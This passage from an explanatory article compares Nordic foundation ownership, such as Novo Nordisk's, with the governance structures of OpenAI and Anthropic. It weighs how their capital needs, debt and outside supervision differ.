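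### What carries over to a company that needs a lot of capital

AI developers can copy how these foundations hold their votes. Novo Nordisk's foundation has kept control of the company even though outsiders own most of its capital, and OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further by attaching control to stock that needs no economic value. The northern European record suggests that investors will buy shares in a company they can't control, and that foundation control can last for generations.

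The financial independence behind that record is much harder to copy. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies with a solid base of equity and enough cash flow to fund much of their own growth. According to the 2023 text of *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II*, companies unable to raise money on public stock markets may grow more slowly. A foundation can ignore unhappy investors for years if its company can live on its profits. OpenAI is losing money and expects to need far more from investors, so its directors know they will have to go back to them.

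Caution about debt may also explain part of the survival advantage, since a company that owes less can more easily withstand a bad year. An AI developer that commits to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing gives up much of that protection, even if a nonprofit elects its board.

Good supervision may be another condition. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of the international evidence, concludes that the model is financially sustainable but needs "a climate of good governance that cannot be taken for granted". Denmark has a public authority that supervises foundations with controlling stakes in businesses, while American attorneys general supervise OpenAI's unusual structure alongside their other work.

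Ben & Jerry's is a poor guide to financial pressure because Unilever had already bought the entire company, so the independent directors never had to persuade anyone to invest in it. They could defy their owner without worrying about the next funding round, which made overreach more likely than it is at OpenAI. Fried expects financial pressure at OpenAI instead, and told Gioino he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreements because its structure made it difficult to go public at a reasonable valuation.
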